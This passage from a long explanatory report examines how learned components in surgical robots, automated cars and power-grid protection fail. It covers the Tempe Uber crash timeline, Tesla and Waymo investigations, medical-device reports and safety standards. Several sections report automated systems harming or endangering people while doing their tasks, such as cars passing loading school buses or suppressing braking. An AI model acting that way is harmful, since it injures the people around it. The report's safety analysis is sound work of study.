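Violations rose as the offline error fell, probably because an offline test contains only situations that the surgeon produced. When a policy is in control, each movement changes the next image, and small mistakes can lead to situations that the recordings do not contain. Similarly, when the team trained the policy without correcting for sensor delays, offline error improved, but the share of episodes in which the robot lifted the tissue fell from 81% to 19%.

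Each percentage comes from only 16 simulated episodes, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large for that. The team tested only one design in animals, so they did not test the relationship there. Even so, a developer who followed the verification stage of AMLAS using only recorded data could have ranked the most dangerous of these five designs first.

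The team chose the design with one adjustable block, which most often reached and gripped the tissue safely. They could not choose based on the fewest violations alone, because a policy that does nothing never commits one.

### What each error does to the patient

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts two thin tubes, the cystic artery and the cystic duct, which carries bile. The common bile duct, which drains the liver, runs close by and must stay intact. If a robot clips the wrong tube, the surgeon can often remove the clip, but nobody can undo a cut, which takes about a second. A severed artery bleeds immediately and the whole team sees it, whereas an injured bile duct may leak unnoticed and make the patient ill days later. Repairing the duct can require another major operation.

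In one recording on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier aims at both tubes at once, and the planner corrects it so that it clips only one. The planner issues an instruction every three seconds, so it can correct a slow approach, but scissors can close between instructions.

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of error in policies that controlled scissors. Policies trained only on an artificial model of a gallbladder sometimes approached the wrong tube on real tissue. Adding 700 clips from surgical videos to the training raised the average success rate by 42 percentage points on real gallbladders with the usual anatomy, and by 23 points on those where the duct and artery had swapped places or were still partly covered. In a separate needle-pickup task, doubling the number of demonstrations on an artificial pad made the policies slightly better on the pad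 but worse on real tissue, so more data from the same artificial setting did not reduce the distribution shift. Even with the videos, success rates on real tissue remained well below 100%.

An error in the displayed instrument position is dangerous when the surgeon cannot see the anatomy directly and relies on the navigation display. In sinus surgery, thin bone separates the instruments from the brain, and the carotid arteries that supply the brain run nearby. Even a small, brief error can be dangerous. Instruments in the rabbit operations moved at up to about 110 mm per second, so a reading that arrives 60 milliseconds late can be wrong by more than 6 mm. If the instrument punctures an artery, the resulting stroke may appear only after the patient has gone home. The surgeon has little chance of noticing this kind of content failure, because a wrong position on the display looks just like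 a correct one.

A robot that misjudges the phase of an operation performs the right action at the wrong time. Yee and colleagues had trained a component to recognise the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps in the live animals, so the surgeon set the phase instead. On a rabbit cadaver, the component had jumped to the last phase, cutting, after a median of 10.6 seconds. The designers did not allow it to return to an earlier phase. In the simulator, a phase predictor trained on video of the demonstrations raised trocar violations from 19% to 50%.

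If the robot moves to the cutting phase too early, it could apply current before it has lifted the appendix clear of the bowel. The burn takes seconds, and a damaged bowel wall can perforate days later. The team therefore set five conditions for applying current: a strong enough signal from the policy, two requests in a row, closed jaws on the cutting instrument, an armed system and the operator's permission. The first four could all be met even if the wrong tissue were between the jaws.

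A failed grasp does little harm by itself, and a robot that detects it loses only a few seconds trying again. If the robot does not detect the failure, it may cut slack tissue or whatever lies behind it. An undetected loose stitch can be worse because the operation appears to have succeeded. If the stitch was meant to close the bowel, the contents can leak into the abdomen over the following days and cause a serious infection. SRT-H recovered from a missed grasp because its developers had included this failure in its training. Researchers are also testing separate detectors for surgical robot failures.

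Stopping the robot is usually safe before a cut. Once an instrument has opened an artery, someone has to keep operating, so stopping is safe only if a surgeon can take over quickly.

### The TruDi reports and device recalls

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are but does not move them. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters examined what followed in a February 2026 investigation, available from Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

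In the roughly three years the device was on the market before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where instruments were inside the patient's head. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after injury to a major artery, and both are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

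Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the device or its AI and any injury.

Reports rose from eight in three years to at least 100 in about four, roughly nine times as many per year. But the FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot establish cause by themselves. The figures also don't account for how often surgeons used TruDi. If they used it far more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if the device had not changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also lead more people to report.

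It is also unclear whether the learned component could have caused the alleged errors. Acclarent described the component as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating a path between two points. A wrong instrument position could instead come from the tracking hardware or a poor match between the patient's head and the scan. To separate these causes, investigators would need logs from the operations and the error rate per operation with and without the learned functions.

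Reports about another product show how much an investigation can change the number of apparent failures. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports itself and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event, but it declined to explain every incident fully.

Recalls give firmer evidence because they are official actions. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in a letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices were linked to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation. According to Tuoi Tre News, this is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The early recalls suggest that some problems were missed in the review before sale. However, the letter covers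 AI-enabled devices of all kinds, and a manufacturer may recall one for a fault unrelated to its learned component.

### Standards and European law

ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and keep checking them after the device goes on sale. To estimate a risk, engineers often split the probability of harm in two:

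probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a robot mislabels the bile duct in one operation in 1,000 and the surgeon stops it nine times out of ten. P₁ is then 0.001 and P₂ is 0.1, so the robot injures one patient in 10,000. The estimate depends on the surgeon's vigilance, which may decline as errors become rarer. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, since the standard contains no limits.

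IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), a standard for medical software development, places software in class C if a failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if only a less serious injury is possible, and in class A if no unacceptable risk remains. Class C requires the most thorough development work. When classifying software, manufacturers must assume that it will fail and may count only protective measures outside the software system. A safety monitor that runs in the same software system as a tissue classifier would therefore not lower the class, however many errors it caught.

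IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment to the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. It covers basic safety and "essential performance", the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk.

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation (EU 2017/745), software that informs treatment decisions is in class III, the strictest class, if those decisions could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. Software that drives a device is in the same class as the device.

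### How the FDA reviews surgical robots

The FDA places all surgical robots in Class II, for moderate risk. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues examined, 44 reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The other five used De Novo, the procedure for devices with no such predecessor. Only 19 had clinical test data, although these included all three robots at level 3. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each cleared by comparison with the previous device, produces a much more complex machine. Robots at levels 4 and 5 may fall into Class III, which requires the strictest review.

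A further problem is that developers may want to retrain a learned component after the device is on sale. American law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and the risks each change could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a company could plan to retrain a tissue classifier on images from a new endoscope and release the new version only if it misses no more bile ducts than before. SAGES, a society of surgeons, notes that the FDA has issued final guidance on such plans, but that regulators designed the existing device classes for products with fixed functions.

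In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on applications for robotically assisted surgical devices. According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the 50-page draft covers subjects including system stability and delays, control of instrument motion and position, software, clinical data and training. The criteria for delay and position are directly relevant to the errors described above. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to address questions about animal testing and simulation.

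A month earlier, the agency had released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the two axes of the agency's proposed risk scheme. The first is what the AI does, which ranges from giving information without directing an action, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971, because less oversight makes harm from an error more likely.

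This reasoning assumes that the supervisor can detect the error and act in time. A surgeon watching a robot approach the wrong duct can stop it, but a surgeon misled by a navigation display may not notice the error, even though the display itself takes no action. A fast cut may also leave too little time to intervene, even under supervision. The scheme's second axis would still place all three cases near the severe end.

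The paper also proposes evaluating devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. Yee and colleagues' results support the second step, since offline tests alone favoured unsafe designs. Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should derive the criteria a device must meet. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA accepted comments on it until 19 October 2026.

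On 2 and 3 December 2026, the FDA held a public workshop on medical robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience so that it could better evaluate the benefits and risks. According to RAPS, the workshop discussed both the safety and the promise of these robots. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that both topics are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

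## Driving: wrongly recognised objects and situations

Unlike most surgical robots, which wait for a surgeon's command, an automated car acts on its own classifications many times a second and keeps moving while it computes them. Its perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to sort objects into classes such as vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. If an object is put in the wrong class, the prediction and the plan can also be wrong, even if the software that produces them works as designed.

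SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself under stated conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver when operating within its operational design domain. These levels do not correspond to the levels for surgical robots.

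### Harmless and dangerous confusions

Confusing two classes of object is dangerous when the car predicts different behaviour for each and the difference changes what the car does. If a classifier confuses a van with a small lorry, the car usually behaves the same, because it predicts that both will follow their lane. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a parked vehicle, the car predicts no movement from someone who may step in front of it. The danger also depends on timing, since labelling a pedestrian as a post does no harm while the person stands on the pavement but can be fatal once they step off the kerb.

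Missing an object is usually worse than misclassifying it, because the car won't try to avoid something it hasn't detected. Sometimes no classifier could have found the object in time. In January 2026 a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Software cannot identify a child hidden from the sensors, but it can slow the car when it detects signs of school drop-off, such as other children and a crossing guard.

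A phantom object is something the software detects when nothing relevant is there, for example a cloud of steam that it mistakes for a wall. Braking for one loses a few seconds on an empty street, but on a motorway the car behind may hit the braking car. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two Teslas that came to a sudden stop on freeways before the impacts. Phantom objects are only one possible cause of such a stop, but the deaths show why braking is not a harmless default.

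Errors with traffic signals also have unequal consequences. A car that mistakes green for red stops needlessly, whereas one that mistakes red for green enters a junction where other drivers rely on it to wait. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must supervise. According to a Chinese news article, 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Owners complained that FSD failed to recognise signals or to stop fully for them. These figures do not measure recognition errors alone, because a car can recognise a red light and still fail to stop.

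A car can also recognise every object correctly but misjudge the situation. A school bus at the kerb, for example, may be parked or letting children off. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA has also told companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. Even a stationary car can do harm at an emergency scene by blocking an ambulance.

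### How delay becomes distance

The distance a car needs to stop depends on its speed v, the delay t before it brakes, and its deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

These figures assume a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The last column gives the impact speed if the car starts to brake half a second after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time.

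| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in half a second | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 9 m | 6 m | 20 mph |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 29 m | 10 m | 27 mph |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 60 m | 15 m | 32 mph |

A classifier that needs a few extra images to identify the right class can therefore turn a near miss into a serious collision.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

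| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
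| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking across the road, but after each change the software had no record of her movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When her class stayed the same long enough for the software to build a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

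The software labelled unknown objects "other". This label came with no goal, so the software assumed that the object would not move and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. It therefore treated unknown objects almost as if they were harmless.

Classifying the woman as a pedestrian would have helped, but the software never did. It assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk either, but it could predict their path from their speed and direction as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, its designers had made no provision for people who cross the road outside crosswalks.

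At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then suppressed braking for one second. This pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator. If braking within the permitted limit could still prevent the collision after the pause, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The software was not designed to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

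According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had introduced the pause because it feared false alarms. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking makes such collisions more likely, although the count does not show how many followed a false alarm.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car, with its limits on braking, needed about 42 metres to stop. It still had about 50 metres when the software first output "bicycle", so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres. If it had braked at once within its limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Tempe's police estimated that the brakes could slow the car at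 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. At that rate the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it travelled while the brakes built up force, so it would probably have stopped just short of her or hit her at low speed. By these estimates, the limits that Uber set to guard against false alarms mattered more than the one-second pause alone.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been looking at a phone, and if attentive would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Volvo's emergency braking could have been a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake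 unit could not rank conflicting commands.

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The crash is therefore an example of functional insufficiency, made worse by decisions about how to handle uncertain classifications.

Afterwards Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and no longer suppressed braking. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence that the software would recognise other unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers already knew about this one. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

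### Cars that did not detect their own poor vision

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a deeper inquiry that can lead to a recall but is not yet a finding of a defect. FSD relies on cameras alone. The investigation concerns failures of a kind of safety monitor, software Tesla added that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver.

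NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust and mist, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

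Tesla has developed an update to the monitor that, by the company's own analysis, might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so there were probably more than nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla for more information about its design strategies and tests.

In such conditions, a working monitor warns the driver supervising FSD, which turns the degraded view into an omission failure that the driver can respond to. If the monitor fails, the car carries on as normal and the driver has little reason to take over.

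### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped or slowed and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation that October because a Waymo car had driven around a bus and past its extended stop arm, close to students who were getting off.

Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a function to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could classify a waiting car as an obstruction to the school bus, and the car would move off. The cars had recognised the bus but misclassified the situation. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall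 in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a human remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

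In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of these, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026), but that period includes the summer holidays. The update may well have fixed the defect it was written for. The January incident had a different immediate cause, and NHTSA has not yet established the causes of the others.

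### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers consider each way a function could malfunction and rate the resulting event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that people may not survive. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

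The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. When all three ratings are at least 1, the table in the standard is equivalent to adding them. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums fall under ordinary quality management (QM). Suppose a fault stops a car from braking for pedestrians in a city. With S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10 and the level is D. If a supervising driver could normally brake instead, controllability drops to C2 and the level to C. The lower level assumes that the driver is paying attention, which the operator in Tempe was not.

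The QM category can hide dangers that do not come from faults. Engineers at Qualcomm give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A feature for hands-off motorway driving is allowed to switch on only where its perception software finds suitable conditions. If the software accepts an unsuitable road, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. The fault analysis rated this event only QM because the driver remains responsible. An analysis of functional insufficiency rated the same event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which is high enough to require further risk assessment.

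That second kind of analysis comes from ISO 21448, which also covers foreseeable misuse. Its central concept is the triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes an insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. For a camera, it might be low sun. Developers look for such conditions, estimate the risk, and then improve the function or narrow the operational design domain. They also have to search for conditions nobody has thought of yet.

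An acceptance criterion sets how much risk may remain. Developers can derive it from several principles, for instance that the car must be at least as good overall as what it replaces, or that the risk must be as low as is reasonably practicable. These principles can conflict, since a car may be safer than human drivers while a cheap improvement is still available. A validation target is the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion permits one collision of a given kind per 100 million kilometres. If such collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, the developer needs about 300 million kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that the car meets the criterion. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA, and would have needed nearly two years to cover that distance. The software would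 also have to stay the same throughout, because a single release can change how the car behaves, as the one that caused the school bus behaviour did. Developers therefore divide the target among types of scenario and add simulations and track tests.

A single limit for each triggering condition may be too crude. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) disturbed the camera images in 1,996 recorded driving clips given to Alpamayo R1, a learned model that outputs a planned path and a written explanation. They used eight disturbances, including fog and four strengths of image noise, and counted a noise strength as safe if it raised the average path error by less than 15%. The highest safe strength was 50 for lane keeping and 70, the strongest they tested, for responding to stop signals. But when a disturbance changed the model's explanation, 11.8% of the stop signal cases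 fell into the two groups with the largest path deviations, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. A developer who looked only at the noise limits would have considered stop signals the safer task. The limit for stop signals is uncertain, since it held in only 56% of random resamples, and a large deviation does not always mean a collision.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI elements inside the vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product must address. The table shows which issues each would cover in a car like the one in Tempe.

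| Document | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | A defective lidar unit |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiency and foreseeable misuse | People crossing away from crosswalks; an operator looking at a phone |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | Whether the training data include people pushing bicycles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole driving system | Whether the braking limits are safe given how late recognition can come |
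| UL 4600 | The safety case | Whether the evidence justifies driving on public roads |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that automotive safety standards do not yet cover planners like Alpamayo R1, so they used ISO 21448 as the closest available framework.

### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". Their tests must meet credibility criteria, and they must have audited safety management for the system's whole life. They must also monitor its performance continuously, and the vehicles must record safety data. The UN expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

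The forum added the same rules to two treaties that have different effects. Under a 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement must put it through its own legislative or regulatory procedure, but does not have to adopt it.

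China's mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, except for automated parking. *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (孙, 2026) reports that manufacturers must improve their safety assurance throughout the product's life and test the system in simulation, in the field and on roads. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, which addresses the kind of inattention seen in Tempe.

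In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, said in a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. This suits the US system, in which manufacturers certify their own cars. The agency is also removing requirements that assume a human driver, and in June it proposed to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

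None of these systems sets a fixed number for "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines it as risk that is unacceptable in the given context by society's moral standards. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer has to show before the car goes on sale that it is free of such risk, and Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarises the benchmark as at least as safe as a human. In the United States the phrase matters mainly after sale, when NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. The Chinese ministry has described its standard in terms of required processes and tests, without specifying a permitted crash rate.

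The human benchmark can also be lenient. Six vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, and the NTSB identified only the Waymo car as automated. A robotaxi that passed stopped school buses as often as ordinary traffic on that street does would not be acceptably safe. Comparing it with a careful and competent driver would be stricter, but someone would then have to decide what such a driver would have done.

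### Whether an unsafe car can meet the standards

Most of these documents regulate how developers work. A company can hold every required review, keep every record and still sell a car that fails to recognise someone pushing a bicycle, because its engineers overlooked that triggering condition or set a lenient acceptance criterion. Qualcomm's hands-off example shows how this can happen even when a team follows ISO 26262 correctly, because the team could arrive at QM and stop there.

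Defenders of the standards can point out that ISO 26262 demands more than good procedure. It also requires specifications, verification and test evidence for individual software components, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. ISO 21448 adds measurable targets. Judging cars by results instead of process would also be difficult, because serious collisions are too rare to count before a car goes on sale.

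Data from the road can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many were dangerous. They prove that even methods meant to use such coarse data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Needless interventions are also hard to identify, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it.

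The criticism therefore applies strongly to ISO 26262 on its own and less to the standards in combination, provided that an independent party examines the acceptance criteria and the evidence. Fixed tests like those NHTSA plans would catch a car that cannot perform a listed manoeuvre, however good its paperwork, but developers can tune a car to a published test. Waymo's school bus update passed the company's own validation in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA was still asking whether it had been adequate.

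## Power systems: acting wrongly and failing to act

An electricity grid cannot pause while an autonomous system works out what is happening, unlike a car, which can usually slow down. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, and when the system disconnects a line, the power it carried moves at once to other lines. If the system leaves a damaged line connected, the current can melt conductors, start a fire or kill someone who touches a fallen cable.

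### What machines decide on a grid

Protective relays make the fastest decisions. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, transformer or generator and checks whether they indicate a fault, such as a short circuit through a tree. If they do, it trips a circuit breaker, which disconnects the equipment. This can take less than a tenth of a second, so no person takes part.

Control room operators usually have minutes to act. Their software estimates the state of the network from thousands of measurements and calculates what would happen if any one line failed. They then switch lines, change the output of power stations or, as a last resort, disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. Some load shedding is automatic and starts when the grid's frequency falls too far.

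Inside a power station, controllers regulate output and voltage, and a separate safety system shuts the plant down if, for example, the boiler pressure rises too high. A battery management system disconnects cells that are too hot or overcharged. If it misses an overheating cell, the battery can catch fire. Disconnecting a healthy battery is also a problem, because large batteries now help to stabilise the grid's frequency (American Public Power Association, 2026).

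### What learned components do in 2026

Engineers wrote the rules behind most of these decisions, and learned components mainly supply information to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes their use in forecasting and in recommendations for control room staff. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, adds predictive maintenance and early warning of equipment trouble. (Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.) The models that come closest to acting on equipment directly are small pre-trained ones, which the guidance says some modern industrial controllers run for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping a process in a known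 safe state.

Relay engineers have moved more slowly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. According to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), its working group on protection was still discussing in July 2026 how and where relays might use AI, and had set up a small team to write a short paper. The group had also discussed research on an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. The tool would not make decisions during operation, but a wrong setting can stay in a relay for years before a fault reveals it.

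Learned components could help most where conventional relays perform poorly. A line that falls on dry ground may draw too little current for a conventional relay to detect, yet still start a fire. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from the IEEE's committee on relays (PSRC), lists using neural networks to detect these faults as an emerging application.

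Researchers have tested learned control of whole power networks mainly in simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. On a grid, the actions might be switching lines or shedding load, and the score would fall whenever equipment overloads or customers lose power. The French grid operator RTE has run public competitions in which such programs operate a simulated network. HADREC, a project that appears in a report from the American laboratory PNNL, applies reinforcement learning to emergency control.

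A program that learns by trial and error would have to cause blackouts on a real grid to learn how to avoid them, so developers need simulators. However, the program can learn only from failures the simulator reproduces. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which surveyed 110 experts, concludes that grid operators must adapt their research and development environments to speed up progress with AI while keeping testing and safety standards high.

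### Dependability and security

Protection engineers divide a relay's reliability into dependability, the degree of certainty that it will trip when there is a fault, and security, the degree of certainty that it will not trip when there is no fault. Security in this sense is unrelated to protection from hackers. A relay could be perfectly dependable by tripping constantly, or perfectly secure by never tripping, but it would be useless either way.

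Engineers can combine relays so that they miss fewer faults but trip wrongly more often, or the reverse. Suppose each relay misses 1% of faults, trips wrongly in 1% of non-fault disturbances, and errs independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip the breaker | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
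| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

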